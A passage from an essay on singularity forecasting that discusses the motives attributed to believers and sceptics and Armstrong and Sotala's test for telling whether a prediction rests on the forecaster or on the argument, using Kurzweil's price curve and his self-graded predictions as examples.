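Believers make similar accusations against sceptics, such as Anissimov's charge of human exceptionalism. Another commenter on Armstrong's assessment accused the volunteers of "defensive pessimism", arguing that people who expect little can't be disappointed and don't look crazy to their friends. Nielsen thought that most scorn for the singularity was superficial, since the idea sounds like science fiction and is easy to laugh at. Even if all this is true of some sceptics, it doesn't affect whether Penrose's argument works, and logicians found the gaps in that argument by examining its steps.

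A forecaster's motives matter more when the forecast depends on their judgement, because readers then have less evidence to examine. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a non-expert's prediction would be more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If so, the reader is relying on the person and not the argument. Kurzweil's curve of computer prices passes this test because anyone can redraw it from the same 49 machines, but the grades he gave his own predictions fail it because they depend on his judgement.
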